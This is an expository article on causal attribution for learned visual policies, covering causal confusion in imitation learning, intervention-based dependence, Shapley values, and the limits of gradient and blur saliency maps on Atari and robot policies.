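# Causal attribution for learned visual policies, from pixels to objects, concepts and goals

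## Visual policies and what it means for them to depend on an input

A visual policy is a learned function that maps images, sometimes with other inputs, to actions, such as a car's steering angle, the next movement of a robot's gripper, or a joystick movement in a game. Causal attribution for a visual policy is the attempt to work out which parts of its input, or which of the objects and facts shown in the input, affect its actions, and by how much. The main practical reason to do this is that a policy can perform well under its training conditions and then fail when they change, because its actions depended on something in the image that had little to do with the task.

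At each time step, a policy receives an observation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. The action changes the world, which affects the next observation. Most policies learn through reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many reinforcement learning methods also train a value function, which predicts the return from a given state. Imitation learning needs no reward and trains the policy on recordings of an expert, often a person. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation, much as an image classifier learns to predict labels.

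Large robot policies are now often vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor actions. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) describes a VLA's input as a single list of vectors, where the first group represents image patches and the second represents the words of the instruction. This format does not guarantee that the network uses both groups.

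Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in use. Policies are more exposed to it than classifiers because a policy's actions partly determine its later inputs, so one early mistake can lead to a state that no demonstration contains.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) provides the standard illustration. It describes two driving policies with the same architecture, both cloned from the same human driver. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings well, because a driver who is braking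 now will probably still be braking a moment later. It fails on the road because the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so A does not brake even when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

That example is a thought experiment, but the paper also reports real experiments of the same form. De Haan and colleagues cloned policies for Atari games from ordinary screens and from screens with a small added number that showed the previous action. Their earlier preprint reports a score of 15.0 in Pong with the ordinary screen and −4.0 with the number added. The score fell from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown and from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro. Despite its lower score, the Pong policy with the added number had a lower error on held-out demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game GTA V. A policy with access to the car's past positions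 predicted the expert better than one without (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989), but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Causal confusion occurs when an imitating policy relies on a correlate or an effect of the expert's action instead of its cause. (A later version of the paper calls it "causal misidentification", but the older name is still the usual one.) Measuring error on held-out data, the usual check in machine learning, does not catch it because the held-out demonstrations contain the same correlation as the training ones.

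Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They point out that a confounder is, strictly speaking, an unobserved common cause, whereas the learner in these experiments can observe the previous state and action. Given unlimited data covering every situation, and a class of policies that contains the expert's, plain cloning would find the right policy. They attribute the failure to self-reinforcing covariate shift (distribution shift in the inputs). For example, if the policy brakes by mistake, "braking" becomes one of its inputs and leads it to brake more. An imitator with error rate $\epsilon$ per step can in the worst case accumulate a loss of order $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, compared with $T\epsilon$ if an expert corrects it in the states it reaches. They also found that naive cloning performed well on the commonly used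 benchmarks.

The dispute affects how to fix the problem. If the problem is a wrong causal model, one should experiment to find the right one; if it is covariate shift, one can reweight or correct the data with a simulator. The dispute matters much less for attribution, because both sides agree that attribution should detect actions that follow a cue which predicts well in the demonstrations but badly afterwards.

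Seven years on, no fix has been shown to transfer from one case to another. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known cases, each of which has had its own fix. A driving policy that receives its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A policy that receives past observations repeats its last action. Manipulation policies follow distractors, or tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. According to the paper, the one general remedy is to ask the expert for corrections during operation, which takes a lot of the expert's time. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) is simple because it relies on knowing in advance that the previous action is the nuisance. De Haan and colleagues' search over possible causes is more general, but it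 was tested in simplified environments. *CofactVLA* (2026) addresses the case where vision overrides the instruction. It runs a second branch of the model without the instruction and compares the two branches to isolate the part of the motion that the instruction accounts for, which would not help a driving policy that relies on a brake light.

Guo and colleagues add their own example, in which a large base model proposes an action $a_b$. When a human operator takes over and performs $a_h$ instead, a small extra network, the residual head, learns the correction $a_h - a_b$, which the system later adds to the base model's output. If the head sees $a_b$, then $a_b$ is both an input and a term of the label, so the head can copy it with the sign flipped and must then learn the operator's whole action. They prove that, for any training set and any per-sample loss, such a head is optimal for the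 residual problem if and only if the base action plus the head's output is optimal for ordinary cloning of the operator's actions. In a simulated task of placing a soft thermal pad, the base model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a head that did not see $a_b$ raised this to 95.0%, while adding one that did see it lowered it to 40.0%.

The theorem proves a little less than it seems to. For a fixed instruction and a deterministic base model, $a_b$ is a function of the images and the robot's state, which the head still receives, so the equivalence still holds after the fix for a head of unlimited capacity. The fix instead makes copying harder. A small network with a handful of corrections cannot reconstruct the base model's action, so it learns something more useful. This is a good engineering solution to one shortcut, but it offers no obvious help with others.

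A robot experiment suggests that reducing a policy's reliance on one shortcut can leave its reliance on another almost unchanged. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ to pick and place objects, then probed it for several shortcuts, with 50 trials per probe. The robot reached for a distractor near the wrist camera in 68% of trials, and lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing in 82%. Adding decoy objects to the training images cut reaching for the distractor to 36% but left lifting the empty gripper at 80%. Adding relabelled recordings of random and failed movements cut lifting the empty gripper to 44% but left reaching for the distractor at 64%.

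### Dependence as the result of an intervention

If every shortcut needs its own fix, one first has to find out which shortcut a policy has taken. That calls for a definition of dependence. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value while leaving the others as they are, and a policy $\pi$ depends causally on a variable if intervening on that variable changes what the policy does. In symbols, write $o$ for an observation in which the variable $X$ has some value, and $o[X:=x']$ for the same observation with $X$ set to $x'$. The policy depends on $X$ at $o$ if there is some $x'$ for which

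$$\pi(o[X:=x']) \neq \pi(o).$$

Attribution concerns what causes the policy's actions, which is easily confused with what caused the expert's. The brake light causes model A to brake, although it did not cause the human driver to brake. Causal questions about a policy are much easier to answer than most causal questions, because anyone with access to the algorithm can change its inputs and run it again. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this point by distinguishing the true features of an object from the numbers given to the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world.

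A toy policy shows what the definition picks out. In a game like Pong, let $b$ be the height of the ball and $e$ the height of the opponent's paddle, both between 0 and 1. The policy has to choose a height for its own paddle, and the right choice is $b$. In training the opponent tracks the ball perfectly, so that $e=b$ at all times. Suppose training produces the policy

$$\pi(b,e) = 0.2\,b + 0.8\,e.$$

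In training, where $e=b$, this equals $0.2b+0.8b=b$, and the policy looks perfect. Any other pair of weights that sum to one would look the same, and more games against the same opponent could not tell them apart. If a different opponent lags behind the ball, with $b=0.9$ and $e=0.3$, the policy aims at $0.18+0.24=0.42$ and misses by almost half the screen. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) report the same problem in agents trained on the actual game. Intervening on one input at a time reveals the weights. Raising $e$ by 0.1 with $b$ fixed moves the aim by 0.08, while raising $b$ by 0.1 with $e$ fixed moves it by 0.02.

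Several other relationships can be mistaken for causal dependence, the most familiar being correlation. In training, the toy policy's aim correlates perfectly with both the ball and the paddle, whatever its weights. Janzing and colleagues use a simpler example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, with two inputs that always have the same value. The second input predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not change the output.

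Gradient sensitivity, the slope of the output with respect to an input, comes closer because it describes the effect of a vanishingly small intervention. In the toy policy, the slopes of 0.2 and 0.8 measure the dependence correctly, but only because the policy is linear. For the nonlinear policy $\pi(b)=\min(2b,1)$, the slope at $b=0.9$ is zero, yet setting $b$ to 0 moves the aim from the top of the screen to the bottom. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) treats this effect, called saturation, as a central obstacle to understanding nonlinear networks. Slopes can also exaggerate an input's effect. The function $0.5+0.001\sin(1000b)$ has slopes as steep as 1, but its output never changes by more than 0.002.

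A network can also encode information that does not affect its output. Researchers often test for encoded information by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the fact, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) intervenes on vision-language models that answer questions about diagrams. It replaces the activations at positions where probes work well with an average activation, does the same at randomly chosen positions, and compares the accuracy of the answers. Only a larger drop in accuracy at the probed positions than at the random ones counts as evidence that the model uses the information. For robot policies, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) concludes that the model's internal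 state holds information about language that its default behaviour does not fully reflect.

### What the task requires

A policy's causal dependence on an input is neither good nor bad in itself. The toy policy's weight of 0.8 on the opponent's paddle is an error only because the game is about the ball. A policy meant to predict the opponent's next shot would be right to use the paddle. To judge whether a policy should rely on an input, we therefore also need to specify which changes should alter its action.

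*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives one for VLAs. It splits the observation into visual information $U$ needed for the task and an irrelevant cue $Z$. The instruction specifies the task $T$. In training, task A always comes with cue A and task B with cue B. The test crosses them, so task A comes with cue B and task B with cue A. A robust policy then follows the instruction, while a shortcut policy follows the cue. In the toy game, the match between $b=0.9$ and $e=0.3$ is a crossing of this kind.

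Liu and colleagues turn the idea into a score. They pair each observation with null edits, which leave the correct action as it was (a decoy off the robot's path, a paraphrase of the instruction), and with causal edits, which change the correct action by a known amount (a moved target, a different object named). Let $R$ be how far the policy's action moves under null edits, relative to the size of the correct action, and let $S$ be the share of the required change that it makes under causal edits, both clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The score, GroundFscore, is

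$$GF = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

Suppose the toy policy starts at $b=e=0.5$. If only the ball moves to 0.9, the policy's output should change by 0.4 but changes by 0.08, so $S=0.2$. If only the opponent's paddle moves to 0.9, the output should not change but changes by 0.32, so $R=0.32/0.5=0.64$. The score is about 0.26, even though the policy performed perfectly in training.

A policy that ignores its input has $R=0$ but also $S=0$, and scores zero. This guards against rewarding robustness that a policy gains only by responding less to its input. When Liu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, the robot took the distractor in 12% of trials instead of 68%, but when told to pick up that same object, it selected it in only 48%, down from 88%.

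In their experiments, more demonstrations alone hardly changed what the policy relied on. Going from 125 demonstrations to 1,000 raised the success of ordinary fine-tuning from 30% to 48%, but its average GroundFscore only from 0.21 to 0.25. With the altered training data, the same increase raised success from 48% to 96% and the score from 0.36 to 0.66. Across 36 checkpoints, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures on the robot, against 0.31 for task success. These results cover one model on one family of tasks, but they match the toy example's prediction that a policy cannot learn which of the two matters from demonstrations that all have $e=b$.

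### The four choices behind every attribution

Although dependence is defined as yes or no, an attribution is a number, and computing it requires choosing the variable, its replacement value, the context held fixed, and the outcome measured. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) similarly classifies 26 existing methods for machine learning in general by how each one removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the feature's influence. Context is a separate choice here because a policy acts over time.

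The variable may be a pixel, a patch, an object, a word of the instruction, an activation inside the network, or a concept such as "the gripper holds the cup". In the toy game, $e$ is a number that one can reset directly. In a real game, it is the height of a white bar on a screen, and blanking out the bar also removes the opponent. An attribution to the patch therefore measures a different effect from an attribution to the height.

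The measured effect of an input depends on the value that replaces it. At $b=e=0.5$, replacing either input of the toy policy by 0.5, the average height, has no effect, while replacing $e$ by 0 moves the aim by 0.4. To avoid relying on one arbitrary value, many methods average over values from the data. They can draw these values independently of the remaining inputs, which is called interventional replacement, or conditionally on them, which is called conditional replacement. For the toy policy, conditional replacement fills in a missing paddle height with the height of the ball, so the output doesn't change and the method misses the dependence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches. Conditional replacement can credit an input that has no effect on the output, and it requires a model of how the inputs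 are related. Interventional replacement gives the model combinations of inputs that did not occur in training. This is not a concern for the toy policy, which has two inputs and a known formula, and the unseen combination $b=0.9$, $e=0.3$ is exactly the informative one. When a neural network is given a half-erased image, however, part of the change in its output may be due to how unusual the image is.

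The context is everything held fixed during the intervention. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), for example, takes one successful run of a robot task, records the policy's inputs at every moment when it plans its next movements, and then feeds in those same inputs under different instructions. Any difference in the planned action is due to the instruction. If the robot had instead carried out each instruction from the start, it would soon have been in different places, with different images as input. Researchers call this the closed loop, where the policy keeps acting after the intervention and the effects reach later states and observations. Closed-loop tests are also legitimate, but they measure the total effect of the instruction on the course of events.

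*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In its example, a vehicle follows road signs that show the direction and distance of its destination. The sign at the first junction makes the vehicle turn right, but the route to the left is just as long, so the sign influences the turn without influencing the length of the trip. The distance on the sign may help predict the length of the trip, even though a vehicle that follows only the arrows does not use it. Researchers have often confused behaviour, outcomes and predictions. An earlier paper by Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), argues that an attribution computed on a value function explains the value function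 as a predictor and does not explain how the agent behaves or performs.

Two studies can seem to contradict each other and both be right if they replace an input with different values and measure different outcomes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports that earlier work by Grant and colleagues found fine-tuned VLAs to be effectively vision-only: with an empty prompt, visual activations alone restored nearly identical behaviour. The newer study changed the wording of instructions instead of deleting them, and measured the effect on internal computation and the predicted action instead of task success. It found that the language pathway was active.

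### When one input can stand in for another

The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, removes one input at a time and records the change in the outcome. Let $D$ be the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ the outcome when only the inputs in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take replacement values. The leave-one-out score of input $i$ is $v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})$. Computing it takes only one extra run of the policy per input, but it can miss inputs that matter.

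Suppose the policy in the toy game aims at $\max(b,e)$, with $b=e=0.5$ and a replacement value of 0. Removing the ball leaves the aim at $\max(0,0.5)=0.5$, and so does removing the paddle, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 0. Yet removing both moves the aim from 0.5 to 0, so together they account for all of it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives an example of the same problem in a small network. Both inputs equal 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient doesn't reveal their contribution either. Covert and colleagues warn more generally that removing inputs one at a time can produce scores near zero for a group of correlated features that matter a great deal together. Images contain many such groups, especially of neighbouring pixels.

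The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, deals with this by averaging. Imagine the inputs arriving one after another in random order, each switching from its replacement value to its real one. An input's Shapley value is the change in outcome at the moment of its arrival, averaged over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

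The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ arrive before $i$. With the $\max$ policy there are two orders. If the ball arrives first, it moves the aim from 0 to 0.5; if it arrives second, it changes nothing. The average is

$$\phi_b=\tfrac12(0.5-0)+\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)=0.25,$$

and by symmetry the paddle also gets 0.25. One of the vehicles in the paper by Beechey and colleagues has the same structure. It turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, chooses at random if it sees neither, and each of the two gets 0.25 of the rise in probability from 0.5 to 1.

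Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the scores add up to the whole difference $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, inputs that contribute equally to every possible set get equal scores, an input that never contributes gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the games' scores. The proof takes $v$ as given, but $v$ already depends on the choice of replacement value. The table shows this for the two toy policies, assuming that heights in training are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5.

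| Policy and state | Replacement | Leave-one-out (ball, paddle) | Shapley value (ball, paddle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2b+0.8e$ at $b=e=0.9$ | drawn independently | 0.08, 0.32 | 0.08, 0.32 |
| $0.2b+0.8e$ at $b=e=0.9$ | drawn to fit the other input | 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| $\max(b,e)$ at $b=e=0.5$ | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $\max(b,e)$ at $b=e=0.5$ | 0.7 | −0.20, −0.20 | −0.10, −0.10 |

With conditional replacement, the ball and the paddle get equal credit, although the policy weights one four times as heavily as the other. Any other weights summing to one would also give 0.20 each, so this version of the Shapley value cannot distinguish the broken policy from one that follows the ball. Janzing and colleagues object to conditional replacement for this reason and recommend interventional replacement, which recovers the ratio of the weights. The last two rows show that changing only the constant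 can turn "no effect" into an effect and flip the sign of the Shapley value.

A Shapley value of 0.25 also does not predict the result of any single experiment. Removing one input from the $\max$ policy shifts the aim by 0 when the other input is present and by 0.5 when it is absent, and the Shapley value is the mean of the two. The leave-one-out figure correctly predicts what will happen if the opponent's paddle disappears from the screen. The Shapley value is the better guide to which inputs the policy uses at all, but it takes far more computation because the sum runs over every subset of the other inputs. Twenty objects in a scene have about a million subsets, and even a small image has too many pixels for the exact calculation, so in practice researchers sample orders at random or group the pixels into larger pieces.

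## Pixel saliency maps: how they are computed and what they show

A saliency map gives a score to every pixel or small region of an image and displays the scores as a heat map. Most methods compute the scores either by taking the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel or by removing part of the image and running the network again. Researchers developed both kinds for image classifiers and then applied them to policies, mostly ones that play Atari games, whose simple, familiar scenes are easy to compare with the map.

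### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the plain gradient map by starting from a linear classifier. Its score for a class is $S(I)=w^\top I+b$, where $I$ is the image written as one long list of pixel values, and the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

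$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},\qquad M_{ij}=\max_c\,|w_{ijc}|.$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the value of the map at pixel $(i,j)$, and $c$ runs over the colour channels. For a policy, $S$ is usually the logit of an action, which is the unnormalised score the network computes for that action before converting the scores of all actions into probabilities. To make the map, one runs the policy on the image, propagates the derivative of the chosen logit back through the layers to the pixels, and takes the absolute value at each pixel. The whole map takes a single backward pass, which is fast enough to use it as a training signal as well as for inspection.

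Simonyan and colleagues describe the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. For a policy, it shows which pixels would most shift an action's score if they changed very slightly. It may not show the effect of larger changes. The policy $\min(2b,1)$ discussed earlier has a slope of zero at $b=0.9$, although a large enough drop in $b$ would lower its output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) adds an objection specific to images. Changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce a picture that the game could never display, so a bright pixel may reflect sensitivity to changes that do not occur.

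Gradient maps are often hard to read, and Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, altered the backward pass to get sharper pictures. Most units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let $x$ be the input to a ReLU and $r$ the derivative signal that reaches it from the layers above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $r$ on when $x>0$ and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks it when $r$ is negative:

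$$r_{\text{below}}=r\cdot\mathbf 1[x>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[r>0].$$

The other steps stay the same. The extra condition drops every unit that lowers the chosen output, so the map shows which image details excite that output through units that raise it. These details are reasonable to look for, but the map doesn't show the effect of any intervention on the image. Springenberg and colleagues call the result "an imputed version" of a gradient.

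A network with two units shows how far guided backpropagation can depart from the true gradient. Suppose a policy aims at the height of the ball, $b$, or of the opponent's paddle, $e$, whichever is lower. It computes this height, $\min(b,e)$, as $h_1-h_2$, with $h_1=\max(b,0)$ and $h_2=\max(b-e,0)$. At $b=0.9$ and $e=0.3$, $h_1$ is 0.9 and $h_2$ is 0.6, so the policy aims at 0.3, the height of the paddle. The true gradient is 0 for the ball and 1 for the paddle. Guided backpropagation discards the signal through $h_2$, because $h_2$ lowers the aim, and so gives all the credit to the wrong object, returning 1 for the ball and 0 for the paddle.

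*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a general test for this kind of failure. A map useful for debugging must depend on what the network has learned, so it should change when random weights replace the trained ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. A second version of the test retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation fails because its maps do not depend on the weights or the training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original test confuses the effect of the model with the effect of the task, and describes custom tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well under a modified test. This weakens the empirical case against guided backpropagation, but the two-unit example doesn't depend on that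 case, and the plain gradient is still safer for causal attribution.

### Blurring one region at a time

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a map based on changes that have a visible meaning. Covering part of the image with a grey square removes information but also adds some, since the square has a colour and edges of its own. They therefore blur. Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M(i,j)$ a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades out over a few pixels around it. The altered frame is

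$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot\big(1-M(i,j)\big)+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Write $\pi_u$ for the policy's logits, $I_{1:t}$ for all frames up to now, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with only the latest one altered. The score of the location is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2.$$

The method blurs the frame around one location, runs the policy, records the score, and repeats this at the next location. Each score measures how much the policy's output would change if it lost the detail around that location in that frame. If the ball in Pong is there, the blur spreads it out and leaves the policy less certain where it is. Greydanus and colleagues use frames of 80 by 80 pixels and sample every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs per frame instead of 6,400. They make a second map in the same way for the value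 function.

This is a leave-one-out score with a blur as the replacement value. Like other leave-one-out scores, it can produce a dark map for a policy that aims at $\max(b,e)$ when $b=e$. Masking many regions at random instead of one at a time, as researchers have since done for VLAs, is one way to address this. Blurring also changes nothing in a patch of uniform colour, so the score there is zero even if the policy depends on the colour. In the racing game Enduro, for example, the sky shows the time of day, and a policy could rely on it even though the map shows little there. The score is also sensitive to changes in the logits that don't affect the policy's behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities, but adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged and, with six actions, would produce a score of 3.

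Memory also makes the maps harder to interpret. The agents in the paper are recurrent, so they carry information forward from earlier frames, but the blur affects only the latest frame. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While it lined up this shot, its own paddle was salient and almost nothing else was, "not even the ball". Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits the game's determinism and has overfitted to this opponent. That may be right, but an agent that has followed the ball for several frames can predict where it is now, so one blurred frame would do little harm even if its play depended entirely on the ball. Blurring the ball in every frame would show whether the agent's play depends on it.

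The best evidence for blur maps comes from an experiment with a known right answer. Greydanus and colleagues encoded a strong expert agent's most likely move in "hint pixels" at the top of the screen and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. Both groups reached human-level scores or better, and their play looked the same, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested. The maps also helped non-specialists. Of 31 students who watched two Breakout agents, 48.4% at first judged the agent that relied on the hints more robust and 35.5% chose the control. With the maps added, the figures were 25.8% and 58.1%.

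This is the same kind of spurious cue as the previous action that de Haan and colleagues printed on the screen, and a saliency map can clearly reveal it. The cue is also easy for the method to detect because it is small, has sharp edges, and stays in one place. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps helped less directly. Several half-trained agents seemed to follow the emptied corridors instead of the ghosts, which led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards and find that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

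### Putting the claims to the test

In the Ms. Pac-Man case, a separate check supported the idea drawn from the map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that such checks were rare. It reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map for reinforcement learning: gradient maps, blur maps, maps that mask whole objects, and maps read off a network's attention weights. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent. They made 46 claims between them, always taking the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

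Two of those three experiments changed the game, which is more informative than collecting more runs of it, as the third did. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route it had taken in training, and the agent went past without eating it. Many of the remaining claims would be hard to test. One is that the agent notices a diver but has "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and another is that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it nears its target.

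Atrey and colleagues explain the gap between maps and claims with a division of interventions into three types.

| Intervention | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | Adding noise that a person can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

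Saliency methods mostly distort the image, and a Breakout screen with a blurred patch doesn't correspond to any state of the game. But the claims based on saliency maps are about things like tunnels and enemies, and testing them requires changing the game itself. In causal modelling, a manipulation is called "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters something else that matters, and whether an edit does so depends on the concept being tested. In the toy game, moving the opponent's paddle leaves the ball in place but changes whether the opponent will return the shot. The edit is therefore a clean test of whether the policy tracks the ball, but a fat-handed one if the concept is who is winning the rally.

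For its own tests, "Exploratory Not Explanatory" uses agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method and Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state an experimenter can edit. Each hypothesis has the same form, in which something is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel at one side, so that the ball gets above the wall and scores quickly. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. If the explanation were right, they expected the saliency to move with the tunnel and stay about as strong. It became weaker when the wall moved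 left and stronger when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still did not carry over. They show these results in plots and give no effect size.

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues edited the score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it at the same intervals with a random number up to 200, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. Over 50 samples of 1,000 steps, the edits changed the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but hardly changed the saliency of the score. For the object-masking map, the correlation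 between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

According to the paper's main text, these correlations are insignificant for all but one of the edits, but in its appendix three of the four have p-values below 0.001. The exception is the frozen score, with a p-value of 0.20. The correlations are still weak, since a correlation of 0.274 accounts for about 8% of the variance. Some of the correlation may also come from how the data were recorded after an agent died, with its reward held at the last value and its saliency counted as zero.

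In Amidar, enemies close to the player looked brighter on the saliency maps, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play, and then moved enemies closer and farther away. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency for each of the five enemies, which should be negative if the hypothesis is right.

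| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that human observers imagined a correlation that was never there. Their numbers for the object map are mixed. (The −0.298 for enemy 2 has a p-value of 0.35, which is impossible with 1,000 frames, so one of the two is probably a misprint.) For the blur map, all five correlations in normal play are negative and highly significant, so the pattern people saw, of enemies being brighter near the player, was real, though modest. It mostly disappeared when the enemies were moved on purpose. Only enemy 1 kept a significant effect, and its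 p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence when there are five tests. This is a better argument for interventions than the one in the paper, because the data from normal play would have misled even a careful statistician.

### What a failed test shows

In their case studies, Atrey and colleagues explicitly assume that the relationship between what a trained network has learned and its saliency should stay the same when the game is edited, because the network itself no longer changes. If the relationship does change, they treat this as evidence against the explanation drawn from the map. But the assumption is false for some very simple policies, so a test can fail even when both the map and the hypothesis are right.

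For the toy policy $0.2b+0.8e$, the gradient map gives the paddle 0.8 at every height. Moving the paddle changes the aim and can lose the game, but the saliency stays the same. Atrey and colleagues found this pattern with the Amidar score, and here it occurs even though the map measures the dependence perfectly. Saliency describes how strongly the output responds to an input, while behaviour also depends on the input's value, so saliency and behaviour need not change together.

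Saliency can also change when the policy's rule does not. With the policy $\min(2b,1)$, the gradient at the ball is 2 when the ball is below the middle of the screen and 0 when it is above, so moving the ball from 0.4 to 0.6 removes its saliency. Similarly, an agent that does aim at tunnels could respond more strongly to a tunnel in one position than in another, for instance because the shot is already decided in one of them.

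So the Breakout result has at least two explanations. The agent may have learned only about a gap in the place where it always digs a tunnel, not about tunnels in general. Or it may have learned about tunnels in general, but respond more strongly to them in some positions than in others. Moving the tunnel and observing where the agent then sends the ball would help distinguish these explanations. If the ball goes to the new tunnel, the hypothesis about the agent is right and the brightness of the map is a poor guide to whether it holds. If the ball goes to the old place, the hypothesis is wrong. Atrey and colleagues included the agent's behaviour in their hypothesis, but their experiment measured only saliency.

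The Amidar score experiment measured the agent's behaviour, and the result arguably supports the saliency map. The map marked the score as important, and changing the displayed score changed how well the agent played. It would have been correct to conclude from the map that the agent depended on the displayed score, but the map could not show how the agent used it.

For enemies, the hypothesis does predict a change in saliency. If an agent reacts to an enemy only when it is near, masking a near enemy should change the agent's output more than masking a distant one. The lack of an effect under intervention is therefore mainly evidence against the hypothesis. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent can avoid enemies by repeating a route that worked before, which would fit its dependence on the score.

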